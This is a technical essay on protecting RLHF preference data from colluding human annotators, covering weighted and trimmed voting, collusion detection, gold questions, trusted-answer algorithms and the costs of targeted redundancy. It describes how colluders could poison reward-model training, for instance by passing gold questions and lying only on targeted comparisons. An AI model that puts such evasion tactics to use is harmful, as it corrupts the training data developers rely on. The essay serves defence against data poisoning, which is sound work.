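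Defences that examine each comparison separately avoid this problem, although they need more votes. Fang and colleagues tested one that splits an item's raters into groups, calculates a weighted average within each group and takes the median of these averages, so a few malicious workers can spoil some groups without controlling the result. This substantially reduced the attack's effect, but the dataset with sentiment scores had ten honest ratings per item, and five votes are too few to divide usefully. Their other defence, which also helped in their tests, applies influence functions to workers instead of training examples and removes workers whose answers have a suspiciously large effect on the estimates. On a small panel, though, a careful annotator who notices an error that others have missed could have the same kind of influence.

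The trimmed average that Guo and Kong recommend doesn't use annotators' records, so colluders gain nothing by behaving honestly elsewhere. Another option is to keep the weights but cap them. In the earlier example with five votes and equally reliable honest annotators, limiting every weight to less than 1.5 times an honest annotator's would reduce the error on the targets from 42.7% to 26.7%, the same as a plain majority vote. The cap would also lose some of the benefit of having real experts on the panel. That seems reasonable for the most influential comparisons, where colluders have most to gain, and developers can still use uncapped weights elsewhere.

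### Honest minorities that vote together

If 20 of 200 annotators collude, only 190 of the 19,900 possible pairs consist of two colluders. Suppose the developer had the 1,400 shared comparisons per pair required in the last row of the table and flagged every pair whose agreement exceeded the prediction by two standard errors. This would catch about 95 of the colluding pairs, or half, but would also flag about 450 other pairs by chance. Clustering reduces these false alarms because the colluding pairs all link the same 20 people, while the chance matches are spread across the whole pool.

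Honest annotators who share an unusual view vote the same way as each other when they disagree with the majority. Suppose 30 of the 200 annotators belong to a community that finds certain jokes offensive, and they sincerely disagree with the majority on a tenth of all comparisons. Their agreement rates would match those in the 10% row of the table. By the working definition of the right answer, their votes on those comparisons are wrong. No statistic based only on these agreement rates could distinguish them from colluders. In the Crowd-PrefRL experiment with the hopping robot, a minority that simply wanted something different received negative weights in the same way.

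Removing such a group can change labels even when the group is far from a majority. If all 30 prefer A on a comparison and 45% of the other 170 annotators agree with them, the whole pool favours A by 53% to 47%. Without the 30, the pool favours B by 55% to 45%. Removing a minority matters most on comparisons where everyone else is closely divided, and some of those will be among the most influential.

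*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) indicates how large such effects can be. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Filtering out the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. The filter also made the data stricter, because the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

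This filter screened for inconsistency, not for people who vote together, so the 18.6% does not measure the damage a collusion detector would do. An honest minority with firm views might easily pass a consistency check. But the result shows that a filter can favour one side even when it makes no explicit reference to anyone's opinions. It would also be hard to predict who will be removed, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering makes the resulting reward models better or worse.

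The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. Removing the 30 annotators would take votes away from 56% of five-person panels. Counting members of the group as one voter when they share a panel would affect only the 16% of panels that contain two or more of them. This would stop colluders from forming a majority by themselves, while still letting honest annotators influence every comparison they judge. The developer can then look for evidence outside the votes, such as shared payment details or answers to trusted checks, before excluding anyone.

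## Using a few trusted answers when many annotators may be dishonest

The voting methods described so far work only if honest annotators are a majority, or close to it. If they are a minority, the developer can't identify the right answers from votes alone, however many it collects. It can make up for this with a small number of trusted checks, which are comparisons whose answers come from outside the annotator pool, for instance from the developer's own staff.

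### Two crowds that look alike

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, use a symmetry argument to explain why votes are not enough. If honest raters are less than half the pool, an adversary can supply an equally large group of dishonest raters who behave exactly like them, except that they shuffle the items. For example, they might give item 7 the ratings that honest raters give item 12. Raters within each group agree with one another and make the usual number of mistakes, so no one can tell from the ratings which group is honest.

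Suppose 80 of 200 annotators are honest. Another 80 vote the same way, except on comparisons about one company's products, where they consistently prefer the response that honest annotators reject. The votes would look the same if the second group were honest and the first were not. The reversed solution of the Dawid–Skene model is an extreme case, in which one group reverses every vote.

If 120 of 200 annotators are honest, no dishonest group can be as large, so a developer with enough votes could look for the largest consistent group. If only 80 are honest, the dishonest annotators could form a larger group, so the developer needs outside information. One trusted answer may be enough if the two groups disagree on that comparison, because it would show which group to believe. When all annotators collude, there is no honest group to compare them with, and Dong, Li and Wang (2021) point out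 in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* that no method can then reliably detect the collusion without a trusted source.

### Checking groups instead of individuals

Steinhardt and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. Let $h$ be the honest share of the pool, so that $h = 1 - a$ if everyone else colludes. At most $1/h$ separate groups can be as large as the honest one, so there are at most five if $h = 0.2$. A manager who rates a few items can work out which of these groups to trust. The goal is to find the top share $\beta$, by quality, of $m$ items rated by $n$ people.

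1. Each rater scores about $k$ randomly assigned items from 0 to 1.
2. After all the raters have finished, the manager scores about $k_0$ random items.
3. An optimisation procedure estimates which items each rater would put in the top share $\beta$, including items that the rater never saw.
4. The algorithm compares each rater's estimated list with the manager's scores, averages the lists of the $hn$ raters who match best, and converts the average into a final selection.

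The third step is the difficult one, because two raters will usually have no items in common. If $\tilde A_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for item $j$, or zero if there is none, the procedure looks for a table $M$ that solves

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j}\tilde A_{ij}M_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le M_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\le \beta m,\quad \lVert M\rVert_* \le \frac{2}{h\varepsilon}\sqrt{h\beta nm}$$

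Row $i$ of $M$ is the estimated list for rater $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of quality that the manager will accept. The nuclear norm $\lVert M\rVert_*$, the sum of $M$'s singular values, is small when a few patterns can generate all the rows. Honest raters agree about which items are best, so their rows follow one pattern, and limiting the norm lets the procedure fill in one honest rater's missing scores from the others. Adversaries can affect honest raters' rows only through this limit on the norm, and most of the proof shows that the effect is small. The limit on each row's sum stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top scores to half of all items.

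When there are as many items as raters, the selected items are on average at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the true best ones if

$$k \gtrsim \frac{1}{\beta h^3\varepsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \gtrsim \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{h\beta\varepsilon}$$

up to constant factors. Neither number grows with the size of the dataset. The manager's share of the work is close to the minimum possible, but Steinhardt and colleagues think that the bound for raters could probably be improved.

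To apply this method to preference data, a developer could treat each comparison as an item that scores 1 if A is better and 0 if B is better, which makes $\beta$ about one half. With $h = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring the constants, the manager would have to give about 780 ratings and each rater 312,500, far more than the number of comparisons in the running example. Even then, a tenth of the comparisons that the algorithm labels "A" could be wrong. The guarantee covers only average quality, so all these errors could fall on the comparisons that colluders care about.

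The assumptions about adversaries are much more realistic. Dishonest raters can collude and know exactly how honest raters behave. Honest raters can be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they make independent errors and rank items in roughly the same order as the manager. The manager rates last, so colluders can't adapt their ratings to the manager's. A developer who escalates comparisons chooses later questions based on earlier ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues leave open whether doing this would save work.

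### Labelling and learning in turn

Awasthi and colleagues wanted to train an accurate classifier rather than produce a list of good items. In their simplest case, where 70% of annotators are perfect, majority voting needs more votes per example as the dataset grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard probability bound, 124 votes per example are enough for a 95% chance of no errors among 1,000 examples. For a million examples, the bound gives about 210.

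Their algorithm avoids this growth by training three moderately accurate classifiers and combining them. Suppose the final error should be at most 1%.

1. Train a first classifier with an error of 5%. This takes far fewer examples than an error of 1% would, so the developer can afford a large majority vote on each.
2. Take a large new set of examples and filter out most of those that the first classifier gets right. Collect careful majority votes only on the examples that remain and on a small random sample. Train a second classifier on a mixture in which the first classifier is wrong half the time.
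3. Train a third classifier on examples where the first two disagree, again with careful majority votes.

The final answer is the majority vote of the three classifiers. Robert Schapire showed in 1990 that if each classifier has an error of $p$ on the examples it was meant to learn from, their majority vote has an error of at most $3p^2 - 2p^3$. When $p$ is 5%, this bound is about 0.7%.

The filter accounts for most of the savings. It asks random annotators about an example one at a time, and discards the example as soon as a majority of the votes so far agrees with the first classifier. If that hasn't happened after a fixed number of votes, it keeps the example. When the first classifier is right, each vote agrees with it with probability at least 0.7. Let $N$ be the expected number of votes until agreeing votes lead by one. With probability 0.7 the first vote is enough. Otherwise, agreeing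 votes are one behind and have to gain two, which takes $2N$ further votes on average:

$$N = 0.7\times 1 + 0.3\,(1 + 2N) \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 2.5$$

The filter therefore uses at most 2.5 votes, on average, on each example that the first classifier gets right, regardless of dataset size. The examples it gets wrong take more votes, but there are few of them. The filter wrongly discards some of these, but it keeps each one with a probability of at least 4/7, which leaves enough to train the second classifier.

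Each annotator answers only one question in this version, so colluders cannot build up a good record before lying. But the developer needs a very large supply of annotators, since a pool of 200 would run out after 200 answers.

### One trusted answer when 40% are perfect

If fewer than half of the annotators are perfect, the majority answer can be wrong and the filter can discard the wrong examples. Awasthi and colleagues then use a few trusted answers, which they call golden queries, to remove dishonest annotators until most of those left are perfect. When 40% of the annotators are perfect, one trusted answer is enough.

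Suppose a pool of 200 annotators includes 80 perfect ones, so at most 120 people can give a wrong answer. The developer asks everyone about a comparison and accepts an answer if at least 140 people agree on it. That answer must be right, because some of the 140 are perfect annotators. If neither answer gets 140 votes, each has more than 60. The developer then gets a trusted answer and removes everyone who disagreed with it. Fewer than 140 people remain, including all 80 perfect annotators, who now make up more than 57% of the pool. The algorithm can then continue as in the simpler case.

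If enough colluders lie to threaten the result, the majority is small, so the developer checks the answer and removes the liars. To avoid this, colluders have to answer correctly. If the share $h$ of perfect annotators is smaller, the developer may have to repeat the step, but never needs more than $2/h$ trusted answers. That is 10 answers if 20% of annotators are perfect and 20 if 10% are.

The algorithm requires few trusted answers but many ordinary votes. It has to estimate how the whole pool would divide on many examples, and five votes give a poor estimate. Estimating the majority's share to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 votes per example from a large pool.

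Colluders could also try to escape the test by lying very rarely. With a target error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm first looks for divided answers in about 300 random examples. If colluders lie on only 20 of the 10,000 comparisons in the running example, the sample has a 54% chance of missing all of them. But the theorem allows the developer to draw examples from any distribution. If the 20 targets are among the 1,000 flagged comparisons and the developer draws the 300 examples from those, the chance of missing them all falls below 0.1%. Influence estimates can therefore make trusted answers more effective if they find the comparisons colluders want to target.

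### When honest annotators make mistakes

Removing everyone who gives one wrong answer is only safe if honest annotators never make mistakes. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, relax this assumption by letting honest workers be wrong with probability up to $\eta$ on any question. In the worst case, all the dishonest workers and a share $\eta$ of the honest ones give the same wrong answer, so the largest possible false majority is

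$$(1-h) + h\eta = 1 - (1-\eta)h$$

A majority above a cautious threshold must be right, apart from sampling error. When the majority is smaller, the algorithm gets a trusted answer and removes everyone who disagrees with it, as before. It now removes some honest workers each time, which is acceptable as long as it removes a larger share of the dishonest workers than of the honest ones.

With an honest share of 40%, a check may remove as little as 5% of the pool. If honest workers are wrong more than about 5% of the time, the check could remove them at a higher rate than everyone else, and the honest share could fall. To rule this out, Zeng and Shen require $\eta < h/16$, which is 2.5% here. If the condition holds, the number of trusted answers needed still doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

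The InstructGPT agreement rate implied an average honest error of about 16%, but the theorem's limit on honest error applies to every question. Colluders could exploit questions where honest annotators err more often than average. Suppose the pool has 80 honest annotators and 120 colluders, and only 60% of the honest annotators answer a hard comparison correctly. If all the colluders also answer correctly, the vote is 168 to 32. That 84% majority is below the algorithm's threshold of at least 90%, so it triggers a check. The check removes the 32 honest annotators who answered incorrectly and no colluders, which lowers the honest share of the pool from 40% to 29%.

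A developer could avoid this by removing annotators only after several wrong answers, or by checking only comparisons on which careful people rarely disagree. Either change would let colluders lie more often without being removed, especially on hard comparisons, where a false answer is easiest to excuse.

Zeng and Shen also show how comparisons between items can replace most ordinary labels. Workers say which of two items is more likely to be positive, and the algorithm sorts the items using their answers. It then needs labels only to find where the sorted list changes from negative to positive. A binary search through 1,000 items takes about ten steps, with a panel of workers at each step. The method needs fewer labels but many more comparisons, which makes sense if comparisons are easier. For example, junior doctors may be able to tell which of two patients is sicker when only a specialist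 can say whether one needs intensive care.

Sorting is less suitable for judging chatbot responses. It assumes that all items can be ranked by a single score, which is doubtful for answers to unrelated prompts. It also requires workers to compare items that end up next to each other in the list, which are often nearly tied. If 40% of workers are honest, the theorem requires those workers to judge even these pairs correctly at least 97.5% of the time.

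### What the theorems ask of preference data

The idea of a perfect annotator makes sense when a question has a factual answer. But when two responses are nearly tied, 45% of careful, honest annotators may disagree with the majority. To be perfect in the theorem's sense, an annotator would have to share the majority's taste on every comparison, and a large, varied pool may contain no such person.

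Awasthi and colleagues also consider pools without perfect annotators. They call training an accurate classifier in this setting notoriously difficult, so they only try to identify the good annotators. They assume that most annotators are good, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and that everyone else has an error of at least $4\varepsilon$. If honest annotators are wrong 16% of the time, the bad ones would have to be wrong at least 64% of the time. Colluders who lie on 2% of comparisons and otherwise do careful work would pass as good.

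Another requirement is that some model in a known family fits every right answer exactly. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, but the number of examples the theorem requires grows with the flexibility of the model. If $d$ measures this flexibility (the VC dimension) and $\delta$ is the chance of failure, the requirement is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

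For a simple linear model with 4,096 inputs, $d$ is about 4,096, and an error of 1% requires about 1.9 million examples, ignoring constant factors. A full reward model is far more flexible and would require even more. These bounds cover the worst case, and real models learn from much less data, but a developer with 10,000 comparisons can't rely on the guarantee.

The methods by Zeng and Shen and by Awasthi and colleagues also assume that every trusted answer is correct. In the version with perfect annotators, one mistaken trusted answer would remove every perfect annotator from the pool. The method by Steinhardt and colleagues is less sensitive to such mistakes because it allows for noise in the manager's ratings and combines many of them to determine which raters to believe.

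Trusted answers can also correct an honest majority that is wrong about a fact. Zeng and Shen cite a finding that more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg).

### Gold questions for preference annotators

Developers usually prepare trusted checks, called gold questions, in advance and mix them in with ordinary work so that annotators don't know which answers will count towards their assessment. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions for preference data should have clear answers and look like ordinary comparisons. They run a reward model over the unlabelled data and choose the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, a reward model agreed with the recorded labels on over 90% of the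 pairs in its most confident tenth.

They tested such questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each annotator chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus of half the base payment for getting both right. For half of the annotators, the gold questions looked like the other comparisons. For the rest, they contained an explicit instruction to select a particular response.

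| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven: both gold answers right | Accuracy on the other seven: at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look like ordinary comparisons | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contain an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic gold questions separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better in this experiment, but it was too small to show that the difference is reliable. With 45 people in each condition and seven answers from each, the 4.1-point difference (11.1 versus 7.0) has a standard error of at least 5 points. Both kinds of gold question predicted accuracy on the other seven comparisons, which is unsurprising because those comparisons also had fairly clear answers.

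In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many answers an expert would have to check to tell whether an annotator is working carefully. In their model, an annotator considers some comparisons properly and guesses on the others. For three public datasets, even the best possible test needed 100 to 500 checked answers per annotator. For a fourth, where most preferences were clear, it needed far fewer.

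Guessing takes far fewer checks to detect when preferences are clear. Suppose 95% of careful people, the expert included, would choose the same response. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons agrees 82.4% of the time. About 70 checks make this difference two standard errors. If only 70% of careful people would choose the same response, the agreement rates are 58.0% and 56.4%, and reaching two standard errors takes about 3,800 checks.

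If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, checking several hundred of them is hardly practical. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that a company with the budget for that could hire experts to do the annotation, but would then have to decide how to assess them. It recommends showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether their answers match. This needs no trusted answers and is often more informative, because an annotator with unusual but stable tastes still passes. However, colluders can also pass by repeating the same lie.

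In both papers, Liu and colleagues also study how to pay annotators based on such checks. If a bonus has a fixed pass mark, annotators can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass, so passing still depends heavily on luck even with many checks. Paying in proportion to measured quality works better in theory. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 reduces the company's loss from imperfect monitoring to about 25% of its previous level under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a pass mark.

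Dong and colleagues study workers who collude to earn more for less effort. The right payments can make such collusion unprofitable, especially if the system can occasionally pay extra for a trusted assessment. They trained a reinforcement-learning system to decide when to pay for one. They expect incentives to have limited effect on workers who want to sabotage the model.

Selective colluders can also pass gold questions by answering honestly except on the comparisons they want to falsify. Choosing gold questions for their clear answers makes this easier, because it leaves out the hard comparisons, where false answers are least noticeable. Clear gold questions do offer some protection against the attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues, which reversed the labels on which a model was most confident, because annotators attempting it would often encounter gold questions.

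### Colluders who share the answers

Gold questions work only if annotators can't recognise them. Developers usually have few of them and reuse them, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites earlier work in which workers noticed the repetition and flagged the questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that workers who share information can identify gold questions because the set is limited, even if the questions are randomised or generated automatically. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the questions they knew to be gold but didn't neglect the others. Colluders trying to corrupt a model would have good reason to answer only the gold questions honestly.

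*Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes a similar weakness in a method that uses gold questions to detect one person operating many accounts. If the person recognises the gold questions, they can answer them correctly from every account.

If each gold question went to only as many annotators as an ordinary comparison, repetition would no longer help annotators identify it. When each flagged comparison goes to five annotators, each gold question should also go to only five. The developer would then need 400 gold questions for each of 200 annotators to answer ten, which is nearly half the number of flagged comparisons in the running example.

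Some developers deliberately tell workers which questions are gold. In tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in photographs, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that combining visible tests at the start with ones at regular intervals kept quality higher than using either alone, and that warnings and bonuses helped further. This is sensible for training and motivating honest workers, but it gives colluders all the information they need to pass the tests.

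The same paper mentions having experts check selected answers after workers have submitted them. This is a better defence against collusion because any comparison might be checked, so colluders have no fixed set of questions to learn. They have also already submitted their answers when the developer chooses which ones to check. Steinhardt and colleagues rely on the same order, with their manager rating last.

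### Sending influential comparisons to trusted staff

The most direct way to use trusted staff is to have them answer the most influential comparisons. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons of weight 10 and 900 of weight 1, the best way to distribute 5,000 annotator votes left an expected weighted error of 12.4. If staff answered the 100 heaviest comparisons correctly and annotators cast five votes on each of the other 900, for a total of 4,500 votes, the expected weighted error would be 7.7.

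The advantage of trusted answers grows with the number of colluders. If colluders cast 60% of the votes and honest annotators never err, five-vote majorities are wrong 68% of the time. Colluders can't affect the comparisons that staff answer unless they have also recruited a staff member.

Staff review is much less effective at identifying colluders. Suppose the 20 colluders lie on 80 of the 1,000 flagged comparisons, and staff review 50 flagged comparisons at random after the votes are in. Those 50 comparisons have 250 votes, of which about two are lies. If honest annotators are right 84% of the time, about 40 others are honest mistakes. The review would correct some labels, but two lies among 40 mistakes would not be enough evidence to accuse anyone.

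If staff can't answer every influential comparison, they should prioritize those on which the annotators disagree. A trusted answer to one of these corrects the label if the majority was wrong and shows which annotators answered incorrectly. Staff should also review some unanimous comparisons, chosen at random with more weight on influential ones, because a panel made up mostly of colluders may show no disagreement.

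On matters of taste, a staff member's answer is no more correct than an honest annotator's. The staff member may also differ from most honest annotators in age, education or politics, and giving that person the final say on the most influential comparisons would make the model reflect those differences. A developer could reduce this risk by asking three staff members separately and leaving out comparisons on which they disagree. Colluding annotators couldn't use this rule to delete comparisons, as they could with HelpSteer3-Preference's rule about invalid responses, because only the staff's answers would determine which comparisons are left out.

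## What targeted redundancy costs

Trusted staff can answer only a small share of comparisons, so ordinary annotators still have to supply most of the votes, and the developer pays for each one. If every comparison gets one vote and a fraction $f$ of them gets $k$ votes instead, the number of votes, relative to one per comparison, is

$$1 + f(k-1)$$

In the running example, the algorithm flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, so $f = 0.1$. Collecting five votes on each flagged comparison and one on each of the rest takes 14,000 votes, which costs 1.4 times as much as single labels. Five votes on every comparison would cost 5 times as much. Starting with three votes on each flagged comparison and adding two more only where those three are split lowers the cost to 1.25 times that of single labels.

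### Protection for the money

Counting false labels understates what the extra votes achieve, because those votes go to the most influential comparisons. A better measure is the share of the dataset's total flip influence that comes from comparisons whose final labels the colluders determine.

Suppose the flagged tenth holds 60% of all flip influence. This is an assumption, since no published study appears to have measured the figure for preference data. Suppose also that colluders cast a tenth of the votes and honest annotators never err. With single labels, colluders decide 10% of the influence. With five votes on each flagged comparison, they decide 0.86% of the influence there and still 10% of the rest:

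$$0.6 \times 0.0086 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.045$$

| Votes | Cost multiple | Influence colluders decide | Points removed per 1,000 extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on everything | 1.0 | 10.0% | – |
| Three on the flagged tenth | 1.2 | 5.7% | 2.2 |
| Five on the flagged tenth | 1.4 | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| Three on everything | 3.0 | 2.8% | 0.4 |
| Five on everything | 5.0 | 0.9% | 0.2 |

Collecting three votes on every comparison protects better than collecting five on the flagged tenth, but it takes 20,000 extra votes instead of 4,000. Of the 4.5% that colluders still decide under the targeted plan, 4.0 points come from comparisons with a single vote, so adding a sixth and seventh vote to the flagged ones would reduce the total by at most 0.5 points.

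The result depends heavily on the assumed 60%:

| Share of influence in the flagged tenth | Influence colluders decide, five votes on the flagged tenth |
|---|---|
| 10% (no concentration) | 9.1% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 1.8% |

The targeted plan matches three votes on every comparison only if the flagged tenth of comparisons accounts for about 79% of the influence. But it does better per extra vote whenever that share is above about 16%. Errors in the influence estimates lower the share because some of the most influential comparisons go unflagged.

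A developer with 4,000 extra votes could also collect three votes on each comparison in the most influential fifth, instead of five on each in the most influential tenth. This is better if the second tenth accounts for more than about 16% of the influence, which it could if influence declines gradually.

If honest annotators are right only 84% of the time, single labels are wrong on comparisons that carry 24.4% of the influence. The targeted plan lowers this to 15.6%. Three votes on every comparison lower it to 15.0%, but cost more than twice as much in total. Most of the targeted plan's improvement comes from correcting honest mistakes, as the error that colluders add falls only from 8.4 points to 7.3.

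### Near-ties

After $k$ votes, the right answer leads by $k(2q-1)$ votes on average, where $q = (1-a)p$ is the chance that a random vote is right. When $q$ is near one half, chance typically moves that lead by about $\sqrt{k}$ in either direction. To keep the lead at a fixed multiple of the chance variation, the developer needs a number of votes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2}$$

This is the same scaling as in Khetan and Oh's measure of difficulty, but colluders make every comparison harder. If a tenth of the pool colludes, $2q-1$ falls from 0.40 to 0.26 at $p = 0.7$, which multiplies the votes needed by about 2.4. At $p = 0.6$, it falls from 0.20 to 0.08, which multiplies the votes needed by 6.25.

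| Honest accuracy $p$ | Votes for a 90% chance of the right label, no colluders | The same, 10% colluders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 23 |
| 0.60 | about 41 | about 255 |

The last figure is larger than the whole pool of 200 people. Asking all of them would settle the matter, since the expected vote is 108 to 92 for the right answer. But doing this for just 20 near-ties would take about 4,000 votes, as many as the targeted plan adds to all 1,000 flagged comparisons.

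### A second vote or a new comparison

The money for a second vote could instead buy a first vote on a new comparison. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, compared these two uses for ordinary classifiers. They fixed the total number of labels and simulated equally accurate workers who made independent mistakes. They collected either one label per example or up to three, five or seven, stopping once one answer had enough votes to guarantee a majority.

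On 12 public datasets, with a linear model and workers who were right 55% of the time, relabelling produced the better classifier on only five. All five had at least 100 features. Three conditions mattered:

- Relabelling helped flexible models, such as decision trees, more than simple ones, because flexible models fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones.
- It helped most when workers were moderately accurate, because extra votes correct few labels at either extreme.
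- It helped more with small budgets. For a decision tree, single labels overtook relabelling at about 60,000 labels when workers were right 75% of the time, and at about 4,000 when they were right 55% of the time.

Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022), in *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, found less support for relabelling. They tested up to 50 simulated labels per example on image classification and on finding names in text. With one exception, a single label per example gave the best results in every condition. Redundancy did relatively better as the budget grew, the opposite of the 2014 result. Both effects seem plausible, because splitting a small budget five ways can leave too few examples to learn from, while with a very large budget the noise can average out without relabelling.

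Their last experiment is closest to RLHF. It used BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Performance stayed mostly the same however they divided the budget, presumably because BERT needed few examples. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, so losing some variety to moderate redundancy may not hurt them much. But judging film reviews is much easier than judging chatbot responses, and the workers were simulated.

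These experiments chose examples at random. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) instead let an algorithm decide at each step whether to label a new example or relabel an old one. The obvious approach, picking the example the model is least sure about, often got stuck requesting labels for the same example. The new labels no longer changed that example's majority answer, so the model didn't change either.

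An alternative, impact sampling, is close to flip influence. It retrains the model with each possible answer to an example and counts how many predictions change. The best version uses the larger of the two effects instead of their average. If an example already has labels, it also divides the effect by the number of further votes needed to reverse the majority. If two examples have the same possible effect, the one with the narrower majority therefore gets another vote first.

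Impact sampling clearly beat the other methods on simulated data with 90 features and a quarter of the labels wrong, but with ten features all the methods did about equally well. On real crowd labels, it was significantly better at identifying sentences that give a person's birthplace. Its advantage at recognising elliptical galaxies was not statistically significant.

Another test on real labels offers some support for relabelling. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods that collect several labels for a chosen example tended to beat those that rely on the single best annotator. Together, these studies suggest that a developer facing only random noise should relabel selectively, and that buying five votes on every comparison is usually a waste.

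### When some answers are lies

None of these experiments included colluders, who change the trade-off between repeated votes and new comparisons in several ways. Suppose the developer in the running example uses the 4,000 extra votes to label new comparisons from the same source. A tenth of those will also be influential, so the number of influential comparisons will rise from 1,000 to 1,400, and the number of false labels among them from 100 to about 140. Each label counts for less in the larger dataset, but colluders still control a tenth of the influence. Using the votes on the 1,000 flagged comparisons instead would reduce the false labels among them to about nine.

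New comparisons that closely resemble the targets can still outvote colluders because, as Shimizu and Wakabayashi point out, training is a kind of majority vote over similar examples. In the group of 400 near-copies described earlier, adding another near-copy with one vote has almost the same effect as adding a second vote to an existing comparison. The group of ten unusual pairs has few close matches. Redundancy is therefore most useful where the developer can't easily produce more comparisons of the same kind.

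The choice of second annotator also matters more. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same expert again can be treated as equivalent to asking a pool of annotators, which would avoid having to find several people. That may be reasonable for occasional mistakes, but a colluding annotator will give the same false label again.

Colluders also lower the vote accuracy, on which the 2014 findings depend. If they make up a tenth of the pool, an honest accuracy of 0.84 becomes a vote accuracy of 0.76, in the range where relabelling improved the labels most. An honest accuracy of 0.60 becomes 0.54, where a few more votes barely improve the labels. Collusion therefore strengthens the case for redundancy on fairly clear comparisons and weakens it on near-ties.

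### Delays, discarded votes and pay

Some training methods update the model continuously as answers arrive, so waiting for votes slows them down. If a tenth of the annotators collude and the rest never err, the first three votes are split on 27% of flagged comparisons, which then need a second round. If the honest annotators are right only 84% of the time, that share rises to 55%.

Asking all five people at once avoids the second round, but the result then has to wait for the slowest person. If each annotator has a 90% chance of answering within a day, all five answers arrive in time on only 59% of comparisons, while at least three arrive on 99%. Using the majority of the first three answers would be faster, but colluders who answered quickly could then decide the label with two members on the panel instead of three, which would raise their success rate from 0.9% to 8.1%. Waiting until three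 votes match takes longer but gives them no advantage for answering quickly.

Choosing the comparisons also takes time. In the experiment on sentences about birthplaces, impact sampling took more than seven hours to choose 1,000 examples, or about 26 seconds each. Lin and colleagues note that a person would take about as long to label one. Their model was only a small linear classifier, and retraining a reward model for every candidate would be infeasible. Influence functions avoid the retraining but introduce the approximation errors described earlier.

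The budget formula counts only votes that the developer keeps. Wang and colleagues excluded about half of all annotations from HelpSteer2 under the filtering rules described earlier. If a developer wants five usable votes per flagged comparison and discards half of what it collects, it has to buy ten, and the cost multiple rises from 1.4 to 1.9. HelpSteer2 also needed about 1,000 annotators, compared with 200 for its predecessor. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the formula leaves out the cost of those reviews.

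Pay rates vary widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150. For jobs open to US residents, the site's *AI Training Rate Card* listed a median of $90 for mathematics and science. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported offers of up to $400 an hour for attorneys and $170 for some physicists.

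Developers pay more than the annotators receive. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, payments to contractors make up 60–70% of gross revenue at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. If the contractors' share is 65%, a developer pays about $77 for each hour of work that pays an annotator $50. If a comparison takes five minutes, the targeted plan's 4,000 extra votes cost about $26,000, and the 40,000 needed for five votes on every comparison cost about $256,000. With attorneys paid $400 an hour, those costs rise to about $205,000 and $2.1 million.

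At such rates, some developers will buy only one expert opinion. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) makes this case for medical images and legal documents, and proposes matching each item to the most suitable labeller. That is sensible when mistakes are unintentional, but a dishonest expert can't be outvoted if no one else labels the item.

### Language models as extra voters

A vote from a language model can cost far less than one from a human annotator. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the costs of labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. Labels from annotators paid £9 an hour cost 8.3 cents each, and labels from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. Comparing two long chatbot responses would cost more with either, but the difference would remain large.

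Developers already use such votes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a group of language models labeled preference pairs, using similar pairs with human-verified labels as examples, and their answers were combined. This method lets a small amount of human work inform many labels, but a false human label could influence the models' votes on many similar pairs, so the examples need careful protection.

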